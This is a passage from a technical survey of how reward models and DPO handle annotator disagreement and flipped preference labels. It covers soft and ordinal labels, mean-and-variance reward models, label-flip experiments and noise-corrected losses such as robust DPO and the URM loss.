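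*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared hard and soft labels on datasets with split votes. With MultiPref as training data, hard labels gave higher accuracy on RewardBench, a public set of test pairs (75.9% against 71.7%), but lower accuracy on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences (57.1% against 59.3%). With HelpSteer3, soft labels gave higher accuracy on both. The two MultiPref reward models did about equally well in best-of-N sampling. In reinforcement learning, the language model trained against the hard-label reward model soon got worse, as scored by a gold reward model.

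Five votes are a poor estimate of what a population thinks. A 3–2 result is compatible with anything from about 15% to 95% support. One remedy is to add an imaginary vote to each side, so that k votes out of N give an estimate of (k + 1)/(N + 2). *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) uses this formula for hate-speech labels. A 3–2 vote then becomes 0.57, with a reward gap of 0.29, and a 5–0 vote becomes 0.86, with a finite gap of 1.79. *VPO* (2024) applies a similar Bayesian estimate to DPO. Label smoothing, by contrast, usually softens every pair's label by the same amount.

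Another option is to train on the individual votes in turn. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, found that this beat soft labels on an image dataset when each image had only a few votes and matched them when the full distribution was available. They also show that sampling one vote at random in each pass has the same expected loss as the soft label, so the advantage comes from how training proceeds. Nobody has shown that this advantage carries over to preference pairs.

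### Predicting a spread as well as a score

With soft labels, a reward model still learns a single gap between two responses' scores, which can't distinguish a mild shared preference from a firm division among annotators. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse what a single score does when annotators are divided. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity.

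They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each answer wins against the others. Borda count ignores how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot that could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 0.1 units of benefit from reading about it, while the other 20% gain 5 units. Mentioning the grant adds 0.92 units per user on average, but the answer that mentions it loses 80% of comparisons with the one that doesn't. No algorithm can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

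Their alternative has the reward model output a mean m and a standard deviation d for each answer, as if each person's score were a draw from a normal distribution:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(d_A² + d_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the loss is minus the logarithm of this probability for the recorded choice. If the means differ by 1, A wins 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2. A second version replaces the normal distribution with a probability for each of several fixed scores.

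HH-RLHF made a good test, because annotators judged half its pairs on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, and the merged data doesn't say which. The researchers measured r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves account for:

r² = Var(m) / (Var(m) + average of d²)

It was 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the merged data, so the model did register the conflict.

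They also tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the merged data preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 30.5% for the mean-and-variance model and 32.1% for the fixed-score version. Ranking answers by the first percentile of their predicted scores, which penalises contested answers, lowered the rate to 20.3% for the mean-and-variance model and 13.4% for the fixed-score version. Accuracy on helpfulness was about two points below the standard model's.

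This approach has a basic limit in telling mistakes from disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues count random human error as hidden context too, so a wide spread shows that labels conflict, but the conflict could come from either mistakes or disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues adapted the mean-and-variance model to use every annotator's label, including ties and strength of preference. A difference of less than 0.5 between two scores counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. Training matches the predicted probability of each label to the share of annotators who gave it. The model flags a pair as contested when the difference in means is small compared with the standard deviations.

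Detection is scored by AUROC, the chance that a contested pair ranks above an agreed one, where 0.5 is random guessing. On MultiPref, a standard Bradley-Terry model scored 0.458 and the new model 0.615, with the same pairwise accuracy of about 66%. The original 2023 loss scored 0.549, but its accuracy was only 53%. On HelpSteer2, the best detector was a model that predicts the whole distribution of 1-to-5 scores, which scored 0.648. None of these detectors is reliable enough to settle individual pairs, but people can use them to choose what to review. The researchers read the 50 prompts that the score-distribution model rated most divisive in WildBench, a chatbot benchmark, and found that 21 involved a dispute over whether to comply and 8 were underspecified.

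The spread is also hard to pin down from comparisons. As Fang and colleagues point out, multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. They fix the scale with two extra yes-or-no labels per answer, which record whether it clears a low bar t₁ and a high bar t₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the normal quantiles of the shares that clear each bar, then

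d = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and m = t₁ + d · z₁

Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1. If an answer clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 2. If it clears the low bar 97.7% of the time and the high bar still 50%, then z₁ = 2, so the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 1.

With these labels, RewardBench accuracy for the MultiPref model rose from 73.2% to as much as 82.1%. But the labels came from an existing reward model or an AI judge, and none of the baselines had access to them, so some of the gain may come from the stronger model's knowledge. Each answer also got one fixed pair of labels from a single source, so the resulting spread may partly reflect how hard that source is to predict rather than how much people disagree.

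A correct mean and variance can still hide a split between raters. If half the raters give an answer 1 and half give it 5, a normal curve with that mean and variance peaks at 3, a score nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that repeated human ratings often cluster or polarise in this way, and trains models that can predict several peaks. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead trains a set of reward functions so that the share scoring answer A above answer B matches the share of annotators who prefer A. A developer can then train a separate language model with each function, but must still decide which users get which model.

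### Ties and graded answers

Annotators can also report how strong their preference is. The simplest way is to add a tie option, so that they don't have to record a near tie as a win. If s is A's score minus B's and c is a cut-off, the model predicts a win for A with probability σ(s − c), a win for B with probability σ(−s − c), and a tie otherwise. When the scores are equal and c = log 2, each outcome has a probability of one third.

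For finer grades, *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) recommends assigning each option a percentage, such as 70% for "slightly better", and training on these percentages as soft labels. This works if the percentages are right on average across annotators.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the cut-offs from the data instead. On a seven-grade scale, they place three cut-offs on each side of zero, and the loss is the negative log probability of the recorded grade. With cut-offs at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, a reward gap of 1 in A's favor gives a 24% chance of "A slightly better", 20% of a tie and 18% of any grade in B's favor. Large cut-offs must be penalized, because a model that has put every training pair in the right band could otherwise keep lowering its loss by scaling up the rewards and cut-offs together.

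The best version averaged 0.843 on RewardBench with Llama-3.1-8B and HelpSteer2, against 0.802 for the best existing method. Across three base models and two datasets, it came first in three of the six RewardBench comparisons.

The researchers then corrupted the training grades by either replacing a grade with a random one or moving it one step up or down.

| Share of grades corrupted | RewardBench, random grades | RewardBench, shifted grades |
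|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.828 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.829 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.808 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.846 |

The results for shifted grades are weak evidence about wrong labels, because a one-step shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses a preference. The shifts also largely cancel out, since Afsharrad and colleagues moved grades up and down with equal probability. They nevertheless call this noise systematic and compare it to annotators who consistently overstate or understate their preferences.

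Random grades do test the model's robustness, but less severely than the percentages suggest, because only three of the seven grades point the opposite way. Corrupting 25% of the grades reverses about 11% of preferences, and corrupting 50% reverses about 21%. Reversals at roughly the rate in this report's central example lowered performance by nearly nine points. The researchers didn't train a Bradley-Terry model on the same corrupted data, so there is no evidence that grades made the model more robust than ordinary labels would have.

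### How much disagreement is plain error

Some disagreement certainly comes from mistakes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared several ways of labelling with a set of carefully checked labels. On objective tasks, people working without AI tools matched 81% of those labels, and people working with the tools matched 87%. On subjective tasks, the tools raised agreement only from 76% to 77%. We would expect this pattern if many disagreements on objective tasks come from failing to check facts.

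Ghafouri and colleagues go further and argue that many labels express no preference at all. They examined 44 cases in PRISM where the same person gave an identical exchange ratings at least 15 points apart. They judged that 57% involved content, such as a greeting, that gave no basis for a preference. In another 32%, people seemed to have formed a view on the spot, as when someone rated a neutral answer about Kanye West as a role model 87 once and 54 another time. The researchers assigned these categories themselves, and only to inconsistent ratings, so the percentages don't describe labels in general. But they weaken the assumption that a split vote always represents two groups with settled values. Training a separate reward model for each group would be pointless if people switched groups from one day to the next.

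Repeated judgements can separate some of these cases. If person i picks A with probability pᵢ, then

agreement with oneself − agreement between people = 2 · Var(pᵢ)

The earlier example had three explanations for A getting 74% of the labels. A reward model fits the same reward gap under all three, but repeated labels from the same annotators on the same comparison distinguish them.

| Explanation for a 74% share | Two people agree | One person agrees with an earlier choice |
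|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same mild preference | 62% | 62% |
| 90% prefer A, and 20% of labels flip | 62% | 68% |
| 74% firmly prefer A and 26% firmly prefer B | 62% | 100% |

Separating the first two rows would take several hundred repeats, but a firm division would show up quickly. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend rewording some items, randomising the order of answers, and having each annotator judge several items that test the same quality. The last can reveal whether people interpret a word like "helpful" differently.

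Some differences between annotators are stable, at least in other labelling tasks. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examined four annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another. They used the labels in different proportions and agreed only moderately (κ of 0.31 to 0.41). *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether a task behaves as if it has one shared truth. The test requires several labels per item and a record of who gave each label.

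Repeating a comparison still doesn't reveal mistakes an annotator makes every time, such as never noticing invented citations. Pointing out the invented citation and asking again can catch these. If the annotator switches, the first label was a mistake, and if a fully informed annotator still prefers the same answer, the disagreement is genuine. A contradiction within one person's labels is also good evidence of error. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) discards pairs where the chosen answer has a lower quality grade than the rejected one, but keeps disagreements about the grades. But if one person chose the answer and another graded it, the mismatch may only be a difference of opinion.

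Most existing data can't support these tests. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, major public preference datasets either have one annotator per pair or merge the votes into a single label. A developer who starts from one of them would need several people to judge a sample of pairs again, more than once, before deciding which labels to remove.

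## How much damage wrong labels do

Researchers usually measure the harm from wrong labels by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of a dataset's preference pairs, then training an ordinary reward model on the result. One study reports that flipping 30% of the labels does little harm to reward models, while another reports that flipping 16% can halve the average reward gap. These findings can both be right because accuracy and reward gaps respond to noise at different rates.

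### Accuracy falls slowly

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models from four base models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They conclude that flipping labels doesn't affect performance until 30 to 40% of them are flipped. The table shows what share of its best accuracy each reward model kept when 30% of the labels were flipped. LMSYS is a collection of votes from a website where users compare chatbots.

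| Dataset | OPT-350M | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

"Unaffected" is too strong, because random guessing already gets 50%. Suppose a reward model's accuracy peaks at 70%, which is 20 points above chance. If it keeps 95% of that accuracy, it scores 66.5% and loses 3.5 of those 20 points. If it keeps 78.9%, as Llama2-7B did on HH-RLHF, it scores about 55% and loses about three quarters of them.

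Llama2-7B lost more than the two smaller models on every dataset in the table, so there is no sign here that size protects a model from wrong labels. The chat version of Llama2-7B did better on HH-RLHF, but its developers had already trained it on part of that data.

Uniform flips do limited damage to accuracy because they only shrink the preferred answer's lead, by the factor 1 − 2ε introduced earlier. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning from comparisons, where flips scale the average update by 1 − 2ε but do not reduce the random variation each label adds. Since the number of labels needed grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², 100,000 labels are worth about 16,000 clean ones at a flip rate of 30% and only 1,000 at 45%. A large dataset has more labels than it needs, so accuracy falls slowly at first and then sharply as the flip rate nears 50%.

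Shen and colleagues also found that reward models on HH-RLHF needed only 10 to 25% of the data to reach 95% of their full accuracy, which allows a rough check of this arithmetic. If flipping 30% of the labels did the same harm as discarding 84% of the data, the models should have kept roughly 95% of their accuracy. They kept 79 to 93%, so the flips probably did more harm than the arithmetic predicts. A plausible reason is that the models memorised wrong labels, which the arithmetic ignores.

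At a flip rate of 50%, the labels contain no information about which answer is better. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports that an ordinary reward model then falls to chance accuracy, while its own method, which uses a language model to judge answers against rubrics, stays much more accurate. Any accuracy above chance at 50% must come from the language model's earlier training, so it's poor evidence that a method learns well from noisy labels.

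### Reward gaps shrink sooner

Wu measured reward gaps as well as accuracy. He swapped the labels on 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the training pairs in HH-RLHF, then trained reward models from DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) for one pass over the data, several times each. From a fitted curve, he estimated that the average reward gap halves when 16.3% of the labels are swapped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

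The DeBERTa models' accuracy fell much more slowly. The table's second column is the factor 1 − 2ε. The last column follows from Wu's figures if the model trained with 50% of the labels swapped was exactly at chance.

| Labels swapped | Lead left in the labels | Accuracy lost | Accuracy above chance that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 0.9 points | 95% |
| 20% | 60% | 2.5 points | 86% |
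| 30% | 40% | 4.5 points | 74% |
| 50% | 0% | 17.4 points | 0% |

Wu calls the accuracy "virtually unchanged" at the swap rates that halve the gap. That's fair for DeBERTa at 16%, but at 30% the model had lost a quarter of its advantage over guessing. Errors in the test labels also make the drops in accuracy look smaller. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong, independently of the model's mistakes, a measured drop of 4.5 points is a true drop of 9. This doesn't affect the last column, because wrong test labels shrink every accuracy's distance from 50% by the same factor.

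A small change in accuracy can also come with many changes in ranking. With 10% of the training labels swapped, the model ordered 11.3% of test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, since two models trained on the same clean labels also order some close pairs differently.

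Wu estimates that 10 to 15% of the labels in HH-RLHF were wrong before he swapped any. Some swaps correct an error, so the two rates don't simply add up, although he describes his swaps as additive. If 12% of labels are wrong and an experimenter swaps a random 30%, the share of wrong labels becomes 0.12 × 0.7 + 0.88 × 0.3 = 34.8%. Swapping 30% still multiplies the gap between the shares of correct and wrong labels by 0.4, whatever the original error rate, so experiments on imperfect data can measure relative damage.

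Bradley-Terry arithmetic is consistent with DeBERTa's halving point of 16.3% but not with Gemma's of 32.6%. For a single pair, uniform flips shrink the fitted gap at least as much as they shrink the lead, so the gap halves at a flip rate of 25% or lower. A clean gap of 2.20 halves at 19%, and one of 4.60 at 8%. Gemma's gaps may still have been far from their fitted values after one pass of training, and the 32.6% estimate relies on a curve with no measurements between 30 and 50%. Wu suggests that larger models may resist noise better, but comparing two models that also differ in design can't establish that, and the Llama2-7B results suggest the opposite.

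As the gap shrinks, other influences on the score become more visible. The Pearson correlation between score and answer length rose from 0.16 in the clean model to 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped, and was 0.15 at 50%. Wu reports a rise to 0.39 at 50%, but that figure is a rank correlation. Swapping half the labels makes them random, so they can't teach a model that longer answers are better. Any preference for length at 50% must come from the pretrained network or from chance imbalances in the swapped data.

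### Why both results can hold

Uniform flips shrink the reward gap between two answers but don't change which one scores higher, as in the earlier example with 20% flips. Pairwise accuracy depends only on that order, so it stays the same. At a flip rate of 30%, an answer that 90% of people prefer still gets 66% of the labels, but its fitted gap falls from 2.20 to 0.66.

Shen and colleagues saw the same effect in their models' predicted probabilities, which moved towards 0.5 as the flip rate rose. The shift was fastest for HH-RLHF and LMSYS, and the researchers suggest that the HH-RLHF labels may have been noisier to begin with. Near ties between answers would produce the same pattern, though, and the researchers also found that HH-RLHF has many pairs of similar answers.

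Calibration error is the average difference between a model's predicted probabilities and how often the predicted outcome occurs. In their tests, the error for a model trained on UltraFeedback fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped. The original model was overconfident on the test pairs, and the noise reduced its confidence. But a model that gives every pair a probability of 50% has a calibration error of zero in this test, so the lower error doesn't mean the noisy model was better at predicting which response people prefer.

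Whether a smaller gap matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, because any increasing transformation of the true reward selects the same best answer. That is exactly true for best-of-N. For reinforcement learning, *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the reward model orders all answers correctly, the optimal language model under the usual KL penalty is better than the starting model. The theorem doesn't guarantee that it is as good as one trained on the true rewards.

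Small gaps between reward scores also slow reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that training makes little progress when the language model's answers all get similar scores, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore work worse in training than a less accurate one whose scores are further apart. Best-of-N tolerates uniform label flips fairly well, but developers who use reinforcement learning should check the reward gaps as well as the accuracy.

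The order survives only under certain conditions. Nishimori and colleagues argue that flips in one direction are equivalent to uniform flips at the average rate, because swapping the two answers in a pair also reverses the label. This holds when the direction depends on arbitrary positions, such as left and right on a screen, but not when it depends on the answers themselves, as in their own example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's. In the earlier example of short and padded answers, such errors reversed the majority with 18% of labels wrong, while uniform flips at that rate would have left the short answer with 56% of the labels.

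The model must also be flexible enough to fit the share of labels favoring each answer in a pair. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) shows that when labels are noisy, the logistic loss can be higher for a perfect ranking than for a useless one. With 20% of labels flipped, a model that ranks every pair correctly with a score gap of 10 has an average loss of about 2.0, while a model that gives every answer the same score has a loss of 0.69. A flexible model can lower its loss by shrinking the gaps, but a more limited one may have to rank some pairs incorrectly to do so.

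### From wrong scores to worse answers

Wu also tested whether corrupted reward models choose worse answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts from HH-RLHF, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest from groups of 1 to 64. The reward model trained on unswapped labels served as the gold reward model. Selecting with the model trained on unswapped labels raised the gold score by 0.335, while selecting with a model trained on 50% swapped labels raised it by almost nothing. The score each reward model gave its selected answers rose with group size, even for the model trained on 50% swapped labels.

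The rising scores are less alarming than they seem, because best-of-N raises the score used for selection even if the scores are random: the highest of 64 is on average higher than the highest of 8. The gain of 0.335 isn't an independent measure of quality either, because the gold model is the uncorrupted version of the same reward model and shares any errors learned from HH-RLHF. When the gold model also selects the answers, the same model is used for both selection and scoring. The test shows that corrupted models choose differently from the clean one, but not how much worse people would find the answers. Wu did not run reinforcement learning.

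Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, controlled the noise more tightly. They used a gold reward model with 11 billion parameters to label pairs of summaries and chatbot replies, then added errors at rates from 5 to 50%. Because the gold model supplied the original labels, they knew the total error rate, not just the rate they had added. They trained a 770-million-parameter language model on the labels with DPO and counted how often the gold model preferred its answers to those of the untuned version. The results therefore describe departures from the gold model's preferences rather than human preferences.

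Below 30% noise, each additional ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still beat the untuned one more than half the time at 45% noise, but lost more often than it won at 50%. We would expect this pattern from the factor 1 − 2ε, because going from 10 to 20% noise removes a quarter of the remaining lead, while going from 40 to 50% removes all of it.

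Gao and colleagues estimate the noise in commonly used preference data at 20 to 40%, which would place many datasets near the steep part of the curve. But they measured noise as disagreement with reference labels, so their figures probably include near ties and differences of taste.

### Errors that fall on particular pairs

Real annotators make more mistakes when two answers are close. To test the effect of such mistakes, Wu swapped every label in the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps and, separately, in the 30% with the largest. With DeBERTa, swapping the close pairs changed the order of 40% of test pairs compared with a model trained on the original labels, and swapping the pairs with the largest gaps changed 23%. Randomly swapping 30% of all labels changed 20%, and swapping half of all labels changed 44%. Swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in Gemma as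 well.

Wu explains this surprising result by arguing that close pairs supply most of the learning signal, but the gradient suggests that flipped labels should do more damage on clear pairs. A flipped label on a pair with a gap of 3 produces a gradient of 0.95, against 0.5 for a pair with no gap. The labels on close pairs also contain less information. If 55% of them favour the better answer, reversing them all leaves 45% correct, whereas reversing labels that are 90% correct leaves 10%. Both architectures showed the effect, so it's unlikely to be specific to one model, but another team should reproduce it on different data before developers base their relabelling budget on it.

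Gao and colleagues found no such difference when they compared labels flipped uniformly at random with two kinds of noise that fall mostly on close pairs. One draws each label from a Bradley-Terry model, and the other adds random errors to the gold scores before comparing them. All three did about the same harm at the same overall error rate.

The two experiments differ in how often close pairs get the wrong label. With the noise that Gao and colleagues used, the better answer always has at least an even chance of being preferred, so enough labels still reveal the right order. Sun and colleagues make the same assumption about human annotators. Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, which makes the worse answer the majority choice there. Real annotators are unlikely to get every close pair wrong, but a well-written false answer can fool most of them. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026)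 tests another systematic error by flipping labels according to answer length, which teaches the model that shorter answers are better. More labels with the same bias would not correct either kind of error.

### How much more data helps

For random errors, more labels do help, and Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, work out when they help most. Their theory covers DPO and related losses early in training. It represents each example by its embedding, the list of numbers the network computes from the text, and assumes that the examples form two clusters with opposite preferred responses. Let N be the number of labels, d the number of dimensions and γ a measure of how tightly each cluster is packed. If the clusters are far enough apart, then with high probability the error rate on new examples is at most

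c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

where c is a constant. This holds as long as the flip rate stays below one half by a margin proportional to ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N), which shrinks as the dataset grows.

The bound changes very quickly with γ. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the exponential factor is about 0.02 at γ = 0.1 and less than one in a million at γ = 0.2. For tightly packed, well-separated data, the flip rate hardly matters until it approaches 50%. For looser clusters, the number of labels must grow at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²). Halving γ quadruples this minimum, as does raising the flip rate from 0 to 25%.

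Im and Li tested the theory on sets of statements about an AI's behaviour, with one preferred response token per statement. Llama-3.1-8B separates the examples well for one behaviour, willingness to make acausal trades, and poorly for another, desire to remove safety precautions. Accuracy held up at higher rates of flipped labels for the well-separated behaviour. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated both sets better and tolerated more noise, while a smaller model separated them less well and tolerated less. They suggest measuring this separation before training to decide whether a dataset needs a noise-robust method. That seems sensible, but choosing between two tokens is much simpler than comparing two long answers. The theory also assumes that flips are unrelated to content, so good separation doesn't protect against a shared bias.

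Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured how the benefit of a reward model grows with its training data. A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters compared 300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used best-of-N on new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers each, and recorded the largest gain in gold score at any N. With M comparisons, the gain closely followed

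a + b · √(log M)

where a and b are fitted constants. In their theoretical model, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of that many draws from a normal distribution is at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean.

In one version of the experiment, the researchers drew the labels from a Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless values. All of these differences came from the randomness that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, not from annotator error. If the true score gaps between answers are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts that about a third of labels will favour the lower-scored answer. A developer who measured 33.6% disagreement with a gold model, mistook it for label flips and corrected for it would exaggerate every preference.

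The same formula fitted the noisy results almost as well. It explained 95% of the variation in best-of-N gains for the smallest reward model (0.6 billion parameters), compared with 99% without noise, and 96% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, also compared with 99%. Aouad and colleagues did not test the largest model (4 billion parameters) on noisy labels. A good fit means that the curve kept its shape, but it doesn't show how much the noise reduced the reward, because a and b can change.

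The formula gives a rough estimate of the damage from uniform flips, if they act like a loss of data. A flip rate of 20% would make 300,000 labels about as useful as 108,000 clean ones. That would lose about 14% of the improvement from increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The loss would be about 26% at a flip rate of 30% and 48% at 40%. Nobody has tested this combination directly, and these figures are probably too low, because the HH-RLHF results suggest that flips do more harm than the equivalent loss of data.

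## Losses that correct for flipped labels

The simplest remedies keep every preference pair and change the loss so that a flipped label does less harm. Each takes only a few lines of code. The two best known push the reward gap in opposite directions.

### Smoothing and unbiased correction

Both methods use the loss that a pair would have if its label were reversed. For the ordinary loss L(s) = log(1 + exp(−s)), reversing the label gives L(−s) = L(s) + s.

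Label smoothing assumes that each label has a chance ε of being wrong, and averages the two losses accordingly:

(1 − ε) · L(s) + ε · L(−s) = L(s) + εs

When the gap comes from a language model instead of a reward model, this is conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in a 2023 note. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it, and then rescale:

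((1 − ε) · L(s) − ε · L(−s)) / (1 − 2ε) = L(s) − εs / (1 − 2ε)

The corrected loss is called robust DPO, and the same formula works for reward models. Smoothing adds a term to the ordinary loss that grows with the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses, whereas the correction subtracts such a term. At a flip rate of 20% and a gap of 2, the ordinary loss is 0.127, the smoothed loss is 0.127 + 0.4 = 0.527, and the corrected loss is 0.127 − 0.667 = −0.540.

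The subtraction makes the corrected loss equal, on average, to the ordinary loss with a clean label. Suppose the true label favors the answer that the model scores 2 points higher. Four times out of five, the recorded label is correct and the corrected loss is −0.540. Otherwise, the label is flipped and the corrected loss is 2.127 + 0.667 = 2.794. The average is 0.127, the same as the ordinary loss with a clean label.

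In the earlier example, where 90% of people prefer A and 20% of labels flip, ordinary training fits a gap of 1.05 instead of 2.20. The corrected loss restores 2.20. Smoothing shrinks the gap further, to 0.59, because it has the same average effect as flipping another 20% of the labels.

Smoothing helps instead by limiting how confidently a model can memorize a label. For a pair with a single label, the ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap s grows. The smoothed loss is lowest where 1 − σ(s) = ε and rises beyond that point. With ε = 0.2, the minimum is at s = log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The gap for a memorized error therefore stops growing at 1.39 in the wrong direction, but the same limit applies to correct labels, even when one answer is far better than the other.

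### A loss with no floor

The derivative −dL/ds measures how strongly a pair's loss widens the gap s in favor of the labeled winner. For the ordinary loss, it is 1 − σ(s), which approaches zero as the gap grows. Smoothing subtracts ε from this value. The correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε), which is one third at a flip rate of 20% and 2 at a flip rate of 40%, so the corrected loss keeps widening the gap no matter how large it gets.

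On a single pair, the corrected loss therefore falls without limit as the gap grows. This is harmless when many similar pairs share a gap, because the flipped labels among them add loss as it grows. But a large model that can tell the pairs apart can keep lowering its training loss by widening each pair's gap in the labeled direction, which is the wrong direction for flipped pairs. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their loss has a larger gradient than the ordinary one on flipped pairs, and argue that the more numerous correct labels outweigh them.

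The random variation that flips add to the corrected loss also grows with the gap. Its standard deviation is |s| · √(ε(1 − ε)) / (1 − 2ε), or 0.67 times the gap at a flip rate of 20% and 2.4 times at 40%. The paper limits this variation by assuming bounded scores, and it doesn't test training a large model for a long time without that bound. Anyone using this loss should probably stop training early or penalize large scores.

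### What the two methods achieved

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-2 Large complete film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 pairs and trained on the result. After reinforcement learning, the average reward was 0.78 with an ordinary reward model, 0.87 with a smoothed one and 0.94 with a corrected one, against 0.99 for clean labels. With DPO, smoothing did worse than the ordinary loss (0.83 against 0.88), and the correction reached 0.99.

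They also trained on HH-RLHF without adding flips. For Llama-2-7B, they report that DPO improved the starting model's win rate against the dataset's chosen answers by 45.8% with the ordinary loss, 39.2% with smoothing and 51.2% with the correction. They tried four flip rates for the correction, picked the most accurate (10%) and used it for smoothing too, which may have put smoothing at a disadvantage.

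Nishimori and colleagues found almost no benefit from either smoothing or the corrected loss. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with DPO on 20,000 pairs each from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and gave the corrected loss the true rate of added flips. With 40% of labels flipped, the win rates on HH-RLHF were 79.6% for the ordinary loss and 79.7% for both smoothing and the corrected loss. On UltraFeedback, they were 55.5% for the ordinary loss, 54.4% for smoothing and 55.2% for the corrected loss.

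The size of the gaps may explain this. When all gaps are near zero, every pair has an ordinary pull of about 0.5, a smoothed pull of about 0.5 − ε and a corrected pull of about 0.5/(1 − 2ε). The three losses then differ only in the size of each training step, and the usual optimizers largely cancel that difference. Many gaps may still be small after a single pass over the data. Even when gaps are larger, correcting for uniform flips mainly changes their size rather than the order of the answers.

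### The same correction with a floor

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also considered correcting the model's prediction instead of its loss. If the model gives the labeled winner a probability σ(s) of being truly preferred, the chance of seeing that label after flips is (1 − ε)σ(s) + εσ(−s), and the loss is

−log((1 − ε) · σ(s) + ε · σ(−s))

This loss is lowest at the right score gap, although they set it aside as biased because its average over flips differs from the clean loss. In the example, the predicted share of labels for A matches the observed 74% when 0.2 + 0.6 · σ(s) = 0.74, so σ(s) = 0.9 and the gap is again 2.20. At a flip rate of 20%, the loss also stays between 0.22 and 1.61, so inflating the scores barely lowers it.

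Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, reach the same loss by another route. They start from a formula that undoes the shrinkage. If g is the gap that ordinary training fits and a = ε/(1 − ε), then

true gap = log((exp(g) − a) / (1 − a · exp(g)))

With g = 1.05 and a = 0.25, this gives 2.20. The formula can't repair a finished reward model for reinforcement learning, because it converts the gap between two answers and reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer on its own. They therefore build it into training, which gives the Unbiased Reward Model (URM) loss:

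−log((exp(s) + a) / (exp(s) + 1))

This equals the previous loss plus the constant log(1 − ε), so the two train a model identically.

The gradient of the URM loss with respect to the reward gap shrinks toward zero as the gap grows large in either direction. At a flip rate of 20%, its size peaks at one third, when the gap is −0.69. At a gap of −6 it is only 0.007, compared with 0.998 for the ordinary loss. A label that strongly contradicts the model's rewards therefore has almost no effect on training.

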